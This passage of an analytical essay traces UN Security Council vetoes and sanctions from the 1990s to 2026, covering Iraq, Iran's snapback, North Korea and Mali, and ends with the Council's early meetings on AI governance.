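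Current allies fared better. Between November 2000 and December 2001, non-aligned members tried four times to get the Council to send observers or a protection force to the Palestinian territories. According to Teixeira, they abandoned two drafts for lack of nine votes, partly because the prospect of an American veto put off some members. The United States vetoed the other two, so the public record contains only half of these failures. None of the four drafts went as far as sanctions on Israel. In Abkhazia, a breakaway region of Georgia, Russia used delay rather than vetoes, letting a UN observer mission continue while obstructing attempts at a settlement.

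Permanent members were also wary of rules that might one day apply to them. Canada and France suggested a standing body to monitor targeted sanctions and the trade in raw materials that financed wars. The United States, Russia and China preferred temporary panels because they worried about a permanent body investigating in their own countries. In July 2002, at the United States' request, the Council asked the International Criminal Court to refrain for a year from prosecuting troops on UN-authorised missions if their governments had not joined the court's treaty. The treaty had taken effect twelve days earlier.

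The great powers enforced sanctions selectively. The United States ignored Iranian arms deliveries to Bosnian Muslims during the Bosnian War, although the UN arms embargo covered all of the former Yugoslavia. Teixeira found that the Council set up expert panels mainly where an important member had a stake in the result. The arms embargo on Somalia had no panel for its first ten years.

### Haiti and Kosovo: a deal and a failure

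China abstained in 26 Council votes from 1991 to 1995, which let it disapprove of measures without blocking them. Its only two vetoes of the decade concerned peacekeepers in Guatemala and Macedonia, whose governments had dealings with Taiwan. When the Central African Republic wanted a UN peacekeeping mission in 1998, China used the opportunity to extract a promise from the country's president to break relations with Taiwan. Britain, which was also reluctant, agreed to the mission in return for French support on Sierra Leone.

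The vote on invading Haiti involved larger trades. On 31 July 1994 the Council adopted resolution 940 by twelve votes to none, with Brazil and China abstaining. According to Voeten, China received a favourable World Bank loan and Russia received American support for its peacekeeping in the former Soviet Union. Voeten's notes misnumber the resolution as 678, the 1990 resolution on Kuwait, so this loan is easily confused with the World Bank lending that resumed after that earlier vote. The Council's record offers some support for the claim about Russia, since the Council had welcomed a Russian peacekeeping force in Georgia ten days before the Haiti vote.

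The United States could easily have invaded Haiti alone, but it wanted the Council's approval. Russia and China had little at stake there, so they could agree in return for little. The sanctions had not removed the junta, even after the Council widened them to nearly all trade in May 1994. The junta's leaders agreed to step down in September, when American troops were already on their way.

Kosovo, a mostly Albanian province of Serbia, was a harder case because Russia did care about the outcome, though nobody cast a veto at any point. In March 1998 Russia voted for an arms embargo on Yugoslavia, and that September for a resolution demanding an end to the fighting, but it would not authorise force. The NATO governments expected a veto, so they never put a draft to a vote, and they began bombing on 24 March 1999. Two days later Russia proposed a resolution to stop the bombing and got three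 votes out of fifteen. In June, after Serbia had agreed to withdraw, the Council placed Kosovo under UN administration, with China abstaining.

In Voeten's model, a superpower that can act alone should be able to get a compromise, but the Security Council reached none on the use of force over Kosovo. The Russian government seems to have preferred losing while opposing the war to sharing responsibility for it, a motive that the model leaves out. It seems less likely that Russia doubted NATO's threat, because NATO had been openly threatening air strikes since October 1998.

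### Disarming Iraq, 1991 to 2003

The Council set its most ambitious limit on weapons technology in Resolution 687 of April 1991, which laid down the terms of the ceasefire after Iraq's defeat. Iraq had to give up its chemical and biological weapons, its missiles with a range of more than 150 km, and any nuclear weapons programme. A new body, the UN Special Commission, was to check Iraq's declarations, supervise the destruction of the banned items and then monitor factories and laboratories so that Iraq could not start again. The International Atomic Energy Agency was to do the same for nuclear work. The embargo would stay until Iraq complied.

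The inspections worked better than their reputation. In 1999 a panel led by Brazil's ambassador, Celso Amorim, concluded that the inspectors had eliminated most of the banned programmes. By 1998 the IAEA had a coherent picture of Iraq's nuclear programme and was ready to move to long-term monitoring. Inspectors could not give the same assurance about chemical and biological weapons. Nuclear programmes are easier to track because they need large, distinctive installations. Iraq had also destroyed some weapons without supervision, so inspectors could not prove that they were gone. Teixeira concludes that complete certainty was almost impossible and that monitoring therefore had to continue after disarmament.

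Press reports in early 1999 revealed that American intelligence had used the Special Commission's work to eavesdrop on Iraq's leaders. The risk of such spying had made it hard for the superpowers to agree on inspections of each other, but Iraq had lost a war and could not refuse them outright.

The permanent members had set no end date for the sanctions on Iraq, so lifting them required a new resolution, which any permanent member could veto. The veto, which could have blocked the sanctions in 1990, could now keep them in place. According to Teixeira, the United States aimed from about 1997 to contain Saddam's government and later to replace it, which left Iraq with little reason to cooperate on disarmament. In December 1999 the Council offered to suspend the sanctions if Iraq cooperated with a new inspection body. France, Russia and China abstained because they found key terms ambiguous,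 and Iraq did not take up the offer.

Iraqi civilians suffered most from the embargo, while the government gained more control over them. In 1991 the Council offered to let Iraq sell some oil to pay for food and medicine, but Iraq refused the terms and accepted a later version only in 1996. The scale of the harm is disputed. The best-known estimate, that half a million young children had died, came from a 1999 survey whose findings later surveys contradicted. But Iraqis did go hungry and public services did collapse, and the embargo lost much of its support abroad.

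By 2002 the United States was preparing to invade. In November the Council unanimously demanded that Iraq readmit inspectors, who returned that month. The permanent members had agreed on the resolution's wording partly because each could read it differently. Early in 2003 the United States and Britain sought a second resolution that would clear the way for war, and France and Russia announced that they would not let it pass. Teixeira points out that the draft had no more than four supporters, so it would have failed without a veto, although many accounts treat the French and Russian announcement as a veto that blocked the Council. Most of the elected members also opposed the draft, and found it easier to say so with France and Russia leading the opposition. The United States and Britain invaded in March and found no stockpiles of banned weapons.

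### Targeted sanctions and what they achieved

Because of their experience with Iraq, the permanent members changed their approach, and the Council increasingly imposed targeted sanctions, which freeze the assets of named people, stop them travelling, or ban trade in particular goods such as arms or diamonds. The Targeted Sanctions Consortium's *Designing United Nations Targeted Sanctions* (2012) reports that all new UN sanctions since 1994 have been targeted. Security Council Report's *In Hindsight* makes the same claim only for the period since 2004, which is consistent with the earlier date.

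Diplomats also tried to prevent another open-ended embargo. From 2000 France led a majority that wanted sanctions to expire unless the Council renewed them. The United States and Britain objected that a target could wait for the deadline. With twelve of the fifteen members against them, they gave in over Ethiopia and Eritrea, which were at war, and later over Sierra Leone's rebels, the Taliban and Liberia. A time limit shifts the advantage of the veto to permanent members that want the sanctions to end, because they can block renewal.

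Thomas Biersteker, Marcos Tourinho and Sue Eckert led the best-known attempt to measure the results, at the Graduate Institute in Geneva. Their study covers 23 sanctions regimes between 1991 and 2014. Some lasted twenty years and changed a good deal, so the researchers divided the regimes into 63 episodes, starting a new one whenever the measures or their main purpose changed. They recorded more than 280 variables for each episode, including, according to the Graduate Institute's codebook (2019), whether a permanent member was affected or involved.

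The researchers judged each episode against three possible purposes. As Biersteker and van Bergeijk explain in *How and When Do Sanctions Work?*, sanctions can coerce a target into changing its behaviour. They can constrain it, for example by making weapons harder to buy, whether or not its intentions change. Or they can signal that it has broken an international norm. Coercion succeeded in 10% of episodes, and constraint and signalling in 27% each.

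These percentages look more precise than they are. In all 56 episodes that the Consortium had studied by 2012, sanctions were combined with negotiations, threats, peacekeepers or other pressures, and the researchers called isolating the effect of sanctions the hardest part of their analysis. Their preliminary figures that year were 13%, 42% and 43%. Adding seven more episodes can't explain the whole fall since then. Even if all seven had failed, success in constraining would have dropped only from 42% to about 37%, so the researchers probably also revised their judgments of earlier cases.

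The study also leaves out comprehensive embargoes, including the one on Serbia and Montenegro from 1992. Stremlau reports a widespread belief that this embargo influenced Serbia's decision to support the 1995 peace agreement for Bosnia. The low success rate for coercion may also partly reflect which cases reach the Council. Biersteker and van Bergeijk argue that threatening sanctions works better than imposing them. If a government gives in to the threat, no sanctions follow and the success isn't counted, so the data are left with the more stubborn targets.

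Sanctions seem to work better when the demand is narrow. The Council wanted Libya to surrender two suspects. Libya handed them over in April 1999 for trial in the Netherlands, and the Council then suspended the sanctions. Governments and armed groups fighting for their survival, or for a religious or political cause, are much harder to coerce. Restricting what they can obtain is more realistic, and is also the aim of most limits on weapons technology.

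### Keeping weapons technology from others

Council members declared at their first summit, in January 1992, that the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons was a threat to peace. For years they did little to act on this outside Iraq. When India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in May 1998, the Council condemned the tests but imposed no sanctions.

The attacks of September 2001 made the permanent members more worried about terrorists with nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. In February 2004, the Pakistani scientist Abdul Qadeer Khan admitted selling nuclear technology abroad. Two months later the Council unanimously adopted resolution 1540 under Chapter VII. The resolution requires states not to help non-state groups that try to obtain these weapons or the means to deliver them. Each state must also outlaw such attempts, secure the relevant materials, control its exports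 and report on its progress to a committee. Teixeira had proposed a very similar resolution and committee the year before, modelled on the anti-terrorism resolution of 2001.

The permanent five negotiated the text among themselves for months before showing it to the elected members. China had a reference to intercepting shipments removed. Other governments complained that fifteen states were writing laws for the whole world.

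Resolution 1540 is unusual in that it also applies to the permanent members. But it does not restrict their own arsenals, and they already had many of the laws it requires. It also defines a non-state actor as anyone not acting under a state's lawful authority, so an equivalent for AI could require governments to keep dangerous systems away from terrorists while leaving a licensed American or Chinese company free to build them.

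North Korea shows how reluctant China was to go further. When North Korea announced in January 2003 that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, China blocked even a statement of condemnation proposed by the United States. Teixeira suggests that China may have feared giving the United States a legal and political basis for attacking North Korea's nuclear sites, at a time when Washington was using old Council resolutions to justify war in Iraq. China's position had begun to shift by July 2006, when it joined a unanimous vote for resolution 1695. The resolution condemned North Korea's recent missile launches and required states to prevent missile-related transfers, but it did not cite Chapter VII. Five days after North Korea tested a nuclear device on 9 October, the Council unanimously imposed sanctions under Chapter VII. Its resolution 1718 banned trade in heavy weapons, nuclear and missile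 technology and luxury goods.

Iran, a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, had hidden nuclear work from inspectors for years. In July 2006 the Council ordered it to stop enriching uranium, which can fuel a reactor or, at higher purity, a bomb. Iran refused, and that December the Council unanimously passed resolution 1737, which banned the supply of sensitive nuclear and missile technology to Iran and froze the assets of people and companies involved.

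The permanent five could agree on these sanctions partly because all of them were recognised nuclear powers under the treaty and none wanted the group to grow. The treaty also supplied a rule, so the Council did not have to invent one, and the treaty's inspectors supplied evidence that a country had broken it. India and Pakistan were harder to punish because they had never signed the treaty and because both had important friends.

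The sponsors also dropped provisions that a permanent member would not accept. Russia was building a nuclear power station for Iran at Bushehr, so resolution 1737 exempted equipment and fuel for reactors of that type. The sponsors also replaced a binding travel ban with a request for vigilance. China voted for a resolution that called for inspections of North Korean cargo, but made clear that it would not stop ships itself. The Iran and North Korea resolutions both cited Article 41, which covers measures short of force, so that nobody could read them as permission to attack. This probably mattered a great deal after Iraq, because it let Russia and China treat sanctions as an alternative to an American war. In 2003, sanctions and inspections had looked more like a step towards one.

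None of these sanctions required a permanent member to slow its own weapons work, and they did not stop the nuclear work of the countries they targeted. North Korea tested a second nuclear device in May 2009, and the Council tightened the sanctions within three weeks. Iran continued to enrich uranium through three rounds of sanctions. In June 2010 all five permanent members voted for a fourth round. Brazil and Turkey voted against it, having negotiated a nuclear fuel deal with Iran the month before.

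## 2011 to 2026: the return of the veto

Russia and China allowed the Council to authorise military action in Libya nine months after they voted for the fourth round of sanctions on Iran. Muammar Gaddafi's government had been shooting protesters since the middle of February 2011. On 26 February the Council unanimously ordered an arms embargo, travel bans and asset freezes, and referred Libya to the International Criminal Court. Gaddafi's troops kept advancing on the rebels. On 12 March the Arab League asked for a no-fly zone, and five days later resolution 1973 authorised states to take "all necessary measures" to protect civilians. Ten members voted for it and none against. Russia, China, Brazil, Germany and India abstained.

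A veto would have been awkward because Gaddafi had few allies and Arab governments wanted action. Russia's leaders were still divided. Vladimir Putin, then prime minister, compared the resolution to a medieval call for a crusade, and President Dmitry Medvedev publicly rebuked him.

Western aircraft first hit the forces threatening Benghazi. Under NATO command, they kept bombing until the rebels had overthrown Gaddafi, whom they killed in October. Resolution 1973 ruled out a foreign occupation force but set no date for the bombing to end. Russia and China complained that NATO had changed a government when it had permission only to protect civilians. But the Western powers could veto any attempt to revoke that permission, just as they could veto any attempt to lift the sanctions on Iraq.

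### From Libya to Syria

Bashar al-Assad's government in Syria was by then killing protesters too. On 4 October 2011 Russia and China vetoed a European draft that condemned the killings and mentioned possible sanctions after thirty days. The Russian ambassador, Vitaly Churkin, said the Council could not consider Syria separately from what had happened in Libya. Security Council Report's *Living with the Veto* (2026) counts eighteen drafts on Syria vetoed since 2011, all by Russia and ten also by China. These included drafts that would have threatened sanctions in 2012, referred Syria to the International Criminal Court in 2014 and imposed sanctions over chemical weapons in 2017.

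The distrust over Libya was probably real, although Russia might well have protected Assad without it. Brazil, India and South Africa had much less at stake in Syria than Russia did, but they abstained on the October draft, and South Africa had voted for resolution 1973. Russia had its own motives for protecting Assad, who bought its weapons and gave its navy a Mediterranean port. Russia and China had also vetoed drafts together before Libya, on Myanmar in 2007 and on sanctions against Zimbabwe's leaders in 2008.

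Russia and China continued to support many sanctions after Libya. They voted for five more sanctions regimes between 2012 and 2017, all in Africa or the Middle East, and for repeated rounds of sanctions on North Korea. After 2011 they mainly resisted draft resolutions that might help remove a government they valued.

The permanent members could still make a deal over Syria when the United States had the option of acting without the Council. In August 2013 a sarin attack killed hundreds of people near Damascus, and Washington threatened air strikes. Russia and the United States then negotiated a plan for Syria to give up its chemical weapons, and the Council endorsed it unanimously that September. The resolution provided for measures under Chapter VII if Syria broke the terms, but imposing them required another vote. Investigators later blamed Syrian forces for chlorine attacks, and when the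 Western powers proposed measures in February 2017, Russia and China vetoed them.

### The count since 2011

Russia cast 38 vetoes between January 2011 and October 2026, China 16 and the United States 12. The yearly figures below come from a count of individual votes, which matches Security Council Report's total of 47 vetoes on 37 drafts for 2015 to 2024. Britain and France have not used the veto since December 1989.

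| Year | Russia | China | United States | Drafts and amendments vetoed | New sanctions regimes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | Libya |
| 2012 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | Guinea-Bissau |
| 2013 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Central African Republic |
| 2014 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | Yemen |
| 2015 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | South Sudan |
| 2016 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | None |
| 2017 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 6 | Mali |
| 2018 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 | None |
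| 2019 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | None |
| 2020 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 | None |
| 2021 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | None |
| 2022 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 4 | Haiti |
| 2023 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 6 | None |
| 2024 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 7 | None |
| 2025 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 | None (Iran's restored, disputed) |
| 2026, to October | 3 | 2 | 0 | 3 | None |
| Total | 38 | 16 | 12 | 50 | 7 |

Eleven of the twelve American vetoes concerned Israel and the Palestinians. Russia's vetoes covered far more subjects, and six of them protected its own conduct in Ukraine. Since 2007, China has vetoed only together with Russia, but it often abstains when Russia vetoes alone, as it did on Mali, Yemen, climate change and weapons in outer space.

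Part of the increase in vetoes may come from sponsors who wanted their drafts to be vetoed in public. Since April 2022, the General Assembly has met within ten working days of every veto, and the members who cast it have always chosen to explain themselves there. This gives their opponents another reason to force a vote.

Some drafts never reach a vote. In May 2026 Bahrain and the United States had a draft ready on clearing mines from the Strait of Hormuz, a shipping route that Iran had effectively closed after the United States and Israel attacked the country in February. According to Security Council Report's *August 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026), the draft apparently had 138 co-sponsors, but China and Russia had concerns about it and would probably have vetoed it. *Russia and China veto watered-down UN resolution* (Lederer and Amiri, 2026) reports that the two countries had already vetoed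 a draft on protecting ships in the strait on 7 April, after its sponsors had repeatedly weakened it in the hope that both would abstain.

### Undoing measures already agreed

Until 2022 no permanent member had vetoed a sanctions resolution on North Korea. In December 2017 all fifteen Council members voted to restrict its oil imports and declared that the Council "will take action" to restrict them further if North Korea launched another intercontinental missile. North Korea launched one in March 2022, and in May the United States proposed tighter sanctions, including a lower limit on oil. Thirteen members voted in favour, but China and Russia vetoed the draft. The 2017 commitment had not limited their power to veto. According to Security Council Report, they had argued during negotiations that the new sanctions would worsen the humanitarian situation in North Korea and do nothing to reduce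 tension.

The UN's sanctions on Mali ended in 2023 after a Russian veto. The Council had imposed them in 2017 on people who obstructed a peace agreement. Mali's military rulers later turned from France to Russia and hired the Wagner Group, a Russian security company. In August 2023 the UN panel of independent experts monitoring the sanctions accused Malian troops and foreign forces, apparently from Wagner, of sexual violence. Russia called the panel a tool of foreign influence. On 30 August it vetoed a renewal of the sanctions and the panel. It then proposed renewing only the sanctions, but its draft didn't get the nine votes it needed, so the sanctions and the panel both ended. The Council had ended earlier sanctions, including those on Liberia and Côte d'Ivoire in 2016, by agreement.

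Russia could not end the North Korean sanctions in the same way because they had no expiry date. But the mandate of the expert panel monitoring them had to be renewed, and in March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal while China abstained. Russia had wanted a time limit on the sanctions. By then Western governments were accusing it of violating them by buying North Korean missiles and shells for its war in Ukraine, so the panel would have been investigating a permanent member. Eleven countries, including the United States, Japan and South Korea, set up their own monitoring team that October. The team can publish evidence, but it lacks the UN's standing and cannot claim to be neutral.

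Members can also disable a panel by refusing to approve its experts. Sanctions committees consist of all fifteen Council members and work by consensus, so one objection is enough. In May 2023 the panel on the Central African Republic reported that Russia had transferred weapons and aircraft there without the required notification. In August Russia put a six-month hold on appointments to the panel, and the panel stopped functioning. In 2026 the United States also complained of delays and refusals over experts for Yemen, according to the Associated Press' *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring* (2026).

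In each case the outcome depended on what would happen if the Council passed nothing.

| Measure | What happened if the Council passed nothing | Result |
|---|---|---|
| North Korea sanctions | They continued | Still in force |
| North Korea expert panel | It ended | Ended in April 2024 |
| Mali sanctions and panel | They ended | Ended in August 2023 |
| Iran sanctions, once a party had complained | They returned after thirty days | Returned in September 2025, though Russia and China deny it |
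| Iran expert panel | It ended | Ended in September 2026, without ever having had members |

### How the Iran snapback worked

In July 2015 Iran agreed with the five permanent members and Germany to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. The United States wanted to be able to restore the UN sanctions if Iran cheated. Under the Council's normal rules this would have taken a new resolution, which Russia or China could veto. Resolution 2231, which all fifteen members supported, used a different procedure, known as snapback:

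1. A party to the deal notifies the Council that another party has seriously failed to carry it out.
2. This starts a period of thirty days. If no member proposes a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted within the first ten, the Council's president must propose one.
3. The resolution needs nine votes and no veto, like any other.
4. If the Council has not adopted it after thirty days, six earlier resolutions on Iran apply again.

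Russia and China could therefore no longer veto the return of sanctions, and the United States, Britain and France could each veto continued sanctions relief.

Russia and China had several likely reasons to accept this rule. Both traded with Iran and disliked the sanctions that the deal lifted. President Barack Obama faced a hostile Congress and could hardly have defended an agreement that let Moscow and Beijing block the return of sanctions, so without the rule there would probably have been no deal. The rule would also expire on 18 October 2025, and it protected contracts signed before a snapback if they complied with the deal. The Western powers had reason to hesitate before using it, because Iran would then probably stop complying with the deal. Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, said in October 2025 that the American and Iranian foreign ministers had settled the rule between themselves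 and that Russia had no grounds to object once Iran agreed. Javad Zarif, Iran's foreign minister in 2015, disputes this, and by the time Lavrov spoke both men had reason to disown the rule.

The United States, which had left the deal in 2018, was the first government to try snapback. In August 2020 it claimed it could still do so because resolution 2231 named it as a participant. Thirteen of the other fourteen Council members, including Britain and France, disagreed, and the Council's president took no action. The United States announced that the sanctions were back, but almost all other governments ignored the announcement.

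On 28 August 2025 Britain, France and Germany triggered the procedure themselves, citing Iran's "significant non-performance". Iran had been enriching uranium far beyond the deal's limits. In June Israel and the United States had bombed its nuclear sites, and international inspectors could no longer verify its stock of enriched uranium. South Korea, which held the Council's presidency, introduced the required draft on 8 September but delayed scheduling a vote because talks on an interim deal were continuing, according to Security Council Report (2025).

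On 19 September four members voted to keep the sanctions lifted and nine voted against. A week later Russia and China proposed extending resolution 2231 by six months, and again only four members voted in favour. Both measures needed nine votes to pass, so the three Western permanent members did not have to use their vetoes. The sanctions returned at 8 p.m. in New York on 27 September. They include an arms embargo, asset freezes and restrictions on missile technology.

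### Why the result was hard to enforce

After the second vote, Russia's deputy ambassador, Dmitry Polyansky, told the Council that "there has been no snapback and there will be ..." (RFE/RL, 2025). Russia and China argue that the three European governments had no right to use the snapback procedure, and that all the sanctions ended permanently when resolution 2231 expired in October 2025. Most other members and the UN Secretary-General consider the sanctions restored.

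The Europeans had a better legal case than the United States had in 2020, because they had never left the deal. But no court was going to settle the matter, and the snapback rule does not cover the many later decisions needed to run a sanctions regime.

In the majority's view, the Council's Iran committee, which resolution 1737 had created in 2006, came back along with the sanctions. It needed a chair, and the Council appoints all its committee chairs as a single package. China and Russia rejected any package that included the Iran committee, while the Western members at first rejected any without it. Security Council Report's *July 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026) describes a Colombian compromise that would have let the Iran committee choose its chair separately. The Western powers accepted, but China and Russia objected because the plan required the committee to meet.

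A dispute over one target left every sanctions committee, from Haiti to South Sudan, without a chair. In August 2026 the deadlock, the longest on record, entered its eighth month. The Council's monthly presidents handled the most urgent work, such as requests for exemptions, but the committees received no regular briefings from their experts. When China was president in May, it declined to circulate the Iran committee's report, so Colombia circulated it in June.

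Russia and China could not stop the Council from discussing Iran, because the veto does not apply to procedural votes. In March and again in June 2026, eleven members outvoted them to hold a meeting. They were more successful in the sanctions committee, where one objection is enough to block a decision. Security Council Report's *June 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026) reports that in April Russia and China opposed an American request to update the sanctions list and rejected every expert whom UN officials had proposed for the panel.

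The panel's mandate was due to expire on 26 September 2026. On 17 September the United States proposed extending it for a year. Eleven members voted in favour and Pakistan and Somalia abstained, but Russia and China vetoed the draft. The Russian ambassador, Vassily Nebenzia, said the draft had no legal basis and that Washington had chosen confrontation. At the General Assembly's debate on the veto, China blamed the impasse on the American withdrawal from the nuclear deal and on two rounds of strikes on Iran during negotiations, according to Global Issues' *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran* (2026). The United States replied that the panel would have exposed banned dealings between Iran and its partners.

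VOA, the American government's broadcaster, carried an official statement accusing Russia of repeatedly buying short-range ballistic missiles from Iran and of supplying Iran with attack helicopters in January 2026. The restored sanctions forbid both. The accusations come from a hostile government, and no working UN panel existed to check them.

Governments that accept the snapback have organised their own enforcement. In January 2026 the United States met forty other countries in Prague to discuss how to apply the sanctions (Iran Watch, *Implementation of Iran-Related United Nations Security Council Resolutions*, 2026). *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions* (Massoud, 2026) reported that by October the United States was seeking a new multinational body to monitor them. These governments can put pressure on banks and shipping companies, but they have little influence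 over Russian arms exports.

The snapback rule restored the sanctions against the wishes of two permanent members, as its designers intended. The restored sanctions affected Iran less than the designers hoped, partly because those two members are among the countries best able to supply it with weapons and technology.

### Climate change and outer space

Two vetoed drafts, neither of which proposed sanctions, tested whether the permanent members could agree on new subjects. These drafts may be a better guide than old sanctions regimes to how the members would treat AI, which the Council first discussed formally in 2023.

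In December 2021 Ireland and Niger asked the Council to recognise climate change as a general factor in conflict. Their draft resolution would have had the Secretary-General include climate risks in the UN's work on preventing wars and report on those risks. It had 113 co-sponsors and received twelve votes in favour, but Russia vetoed it. India also voted against it, and China abstained.

Nebenzia argued that the draft turned a scientific and economic issue into a political one and distracted from the real causes of conflicts. He warned that it could give the Council a pretext to intervene in almost any country. India, then an elected member, said that climate policy belonged in the UN's climate negotiations, where every country has a voice and rich countries have promised money. It argued that moving the subject to the Council would let a few powerful states decide. China wanted rich countries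 to keep their promises and doubted that the draft would help.

The Council had previously accepted that climate change contributed to particular conflicts, such as the one around Lake Chad in 2017. Russia objected to a general rule. The Council's earlier general rules, on terrorism and on weapons of mass destruction, targeted terrorists and smugglers. A general finding on climate change could have drawn attention to the policies of major governments, including that of Russia, which depends on oil and gas exports.

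The draft on outer space dealt directly with the permanent members' own weapons. In February 2024 American officials said Russia was developing a nuclear weapon to destroy satellites. In April the United States and Japan submitted the draft, which affirmed the 1967 Outer Space Treaty's ban on placing nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction in orbit. It also called on states not to develop such weapons for use in orbit, which the treaty does not expressly forbid. Thirteen members voted in favour, Russia vetoed it and China abstained.

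Russia argued that the treaty already contained the ban and that the draft was a political trick. It asked why the text covered only weapons of mass destruction, and accused Washington of hiding its lack of interest in keeping other weapons out of space. Russia and China had proposed an amendment to cover all weapons, but it received only seven votes. The American ambassador, Linda Thomas-Greenfield, asked why a government following the rules would refuse to reaffirm them.

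In May, Russia submitted its own draft, which called for keeping all weapons out of space. Seven members voted for it, seven voted against and Switzerland abstained. The United States called it a diversion and said that nobody could verify such a ban. The point about verification has some merit, because a satellite that can approach and repair another satellite can also damage it. But the United States also had programmes that a broader ban might have restricted.

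Each side proposed a limit that would mainly have embarrassed or constrained the other. The American draft was vetoed even though it would have added almost nothing to existing law and provided for no inspections or penalties. The veto therefore probably had more to do with the American accusation and the war in Ukraine than with what the text required. The failure suggests that the permanent members found it hard to repeat even an existing promise about their own weapons while accusing each other of breaking it.

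### What still passes

Despite the vetoes, the Council can still agree on sanctions. In October 2022, eight months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, all fifteen members voted to sanction gang leaders in Haiti. The Council has kept those sanctions since, although Russia abstained on the latest renewal, on 14 October 2026, according to Xinhua's *UN Security Council renews Haiti sanctions regime* (2026). In June the Council unanimously passed sanctions on armed groups in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. In November, according to Xinhua's *UN Security Council renews mandate of expert panel assisting Al-Shabaab Sanctions Committee* (2026), it unanimously renewed the expert panel on al-Shabaab, a jihadist group in Somalia, and the right to search ships for the group's weapons.

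The UN had fourteen sanctions regimes in late 2023, after Mali's had ended. The same fourteen were in force in mid-September 2026, or fifteen if Iran's is counted. The Bank of Mauritius, which has to tell local banks which sanctions to apply, lists fifteen.

The Council sometimes renews sanctions unanimously even though its members disagree about them. On 11 September 2026 the Council extended its sanctions on Sudan unanimously, but only until 9 October. Xinhua's *UN Security Council approves technical rollover of Sudan sanctions* (2026) explains that the members needed more time to negotiate. The United States wanted to extend the arms embargo from Darfur to the whole country, and Russia and China opposed this.

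The permanent members can also still agree on larger matters, or at least abstain. In November 2025 the Council endorsed an American ceasefire plan for Gaza, with Russia and China abstaining. That month it also lifted sanctions on Syria's new president, Ahmed al-Sharaa, a former jihadist leader whose forces had overthrown Assad.

Agreement has nevertheless become rarer. The Council adopted 84% of its resolutions unanimously between 2014 and 2023, but 65% in 2024, 61% in 2025 and 57% in the first half of 2026, though the last figure covers only fourteen resolutions. The Council adopted 44 resolutions in 2025, the fewest since 1991.

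When two powers fail to agree, both can end up with a result that neither proposed. On 30 October 2026 Russia vetoed an American draft on Western Sahara, a territory that Morocco claims. *Rival US and Russia resolutions on disputed Western Sahara are defeated* (Lederer, 2026) reports that the draft backed Moroccan sovereignty and would have closed the UN's peacekeeping mission in April 2027. Russia then proposed extending the mission for another year, but only three members voted for that. Either draft would have kept the mission going for at least six months, but because neither passed, its mandate expired on 31 October.

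### How exceptional were the 1990s?

Vetoes were exceptionally rare in the 1990s, when permanent members vetoed ten drafts, the fewest of any decade in the UN's history. Up to May 1990, they had vetoed an average of about 4.4 drafts a year, including votes on UN membership. They vetoed fourteen from 2000 to 2010, or about 1.3 a year, and fifty from 2011 to October 2026, or about 3.2 a year.

The recent rate is about 4.2 a year if we count individual vetoes instead of vetoed drafts, slightly above the Cold War rate of 3.9 excluding membership votes. However, the recent figure is inflated because a draft that Russia and China both veto counts twice.

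The Council still created seven sanctions regimes between 2011 and 2026, far more than during the Cold War. Six of the seven date from 2017 or earlier, so the slowdown came several years after the vetoes on Syria began. The slowdown may partly reflect a shortage of new targets, since the Council had already sanctioned many of the countries at war. But it imposed no mandatory sanctions on Myanmar after the army seized power there in 2021, and it did not widen the arms embargo on Sudan when the civil war spread far beyond Darfur after 2023.

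The conditions that made agreement easier in the 1990s have mostly disappeared. Russia now has partners to protect in Africa and the Middle East and is at war with a country that the West is arming. China is much richer and more willing to vote against Western drafts, at least when Russia does too.

The Council's broad reading of a "threat to the peace" has survived from the 1990s. In 2022 no Council member voted against applying it to gangs in Haiti's capital. Haiti was weak, its government had asked for help, and no permanent member was protecting the gangs.

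## 2023 to 2026: AI at the Council and between Washington and Beijing

Unlike Haiti's gangs, the companies that build frontier AI have protectors on the Council. The United States or China could veto any measure that restricted its own developers. The Council has discussed AI since July 2023 but has not passed a resolution limiting it.

| Date | Subject of the meeting | What came of it |
|---|---|---|
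| 18 July 2023 | AI in general | Statements |
| 19 December 2024 | AI in general | Statements; the General Assembly passed a resolution on military AI five days later |
| 24 September 2025 | AI's uses and risks for peace and security | Statements; four Council members issued a joint text that December |
| 23 September 2026 | Safety risks from frontier AI | Statements; the Paris Call of November cites the meeting |
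| 24 November 2026 | Conflict resolution and rapid technological change | Statements, including an appeal by the Secretary-General for common rules |

### The first three meetings

Britain called the Security Council's first meeting on the risks of AI. The British foreign secretary, James Cleverly, said AI would "fundamentally alter every aspect of human life", according to ThePrint's *UN Security Council holds first meeting to address risks of artificial intelligence*. China said the technology should not become a "runaway horse". The United States warned against using it to censor or repress people, probably with China in mind. Russia's deputy ambassador questioned whether the Council should be discussing AI at all.

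In December 2024 the United States brought AI to the Council. Secretary of State Antony Blinken said that AI could do "enormous good" but could also make cyberattacks more destructive and harder to trace (VOA, *Ensuring Artificial Intelligence Remains a Force for Good*). Britain's deputy ambassador, James Kariuki, thanked Washington for its "international leadership" in AI governance (*AI presents significant opportunities to support international peace and security*). Secretary-General António Guterres urged the Council to act decisively on international guardrails (UN Geneva 2024, *Humanity’s fate can’t be left to algorithms, UN chief tells Security Council*). China's ambassador, Fu Cong, said that AI was not a cake for a small group of people and that China opposed "discriminatory barriers" (Zhang 2024, *AI is not a cake for a small group of people*). By then Washington was restricting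 sales of advanced chips to China.

Nine months later, the American position had reversed. Donald Trump had returned to the presidency, and in September 2025 his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Council that the UN would not dictate American AI policy. The Lexington Institute's *Kratsios On AI*, a sympathetic commentary, calls the tone "respectful but firm". Soviet policy towards the Council had also changed quickly under a new leader in the 1980s, but it had become more cooperative.

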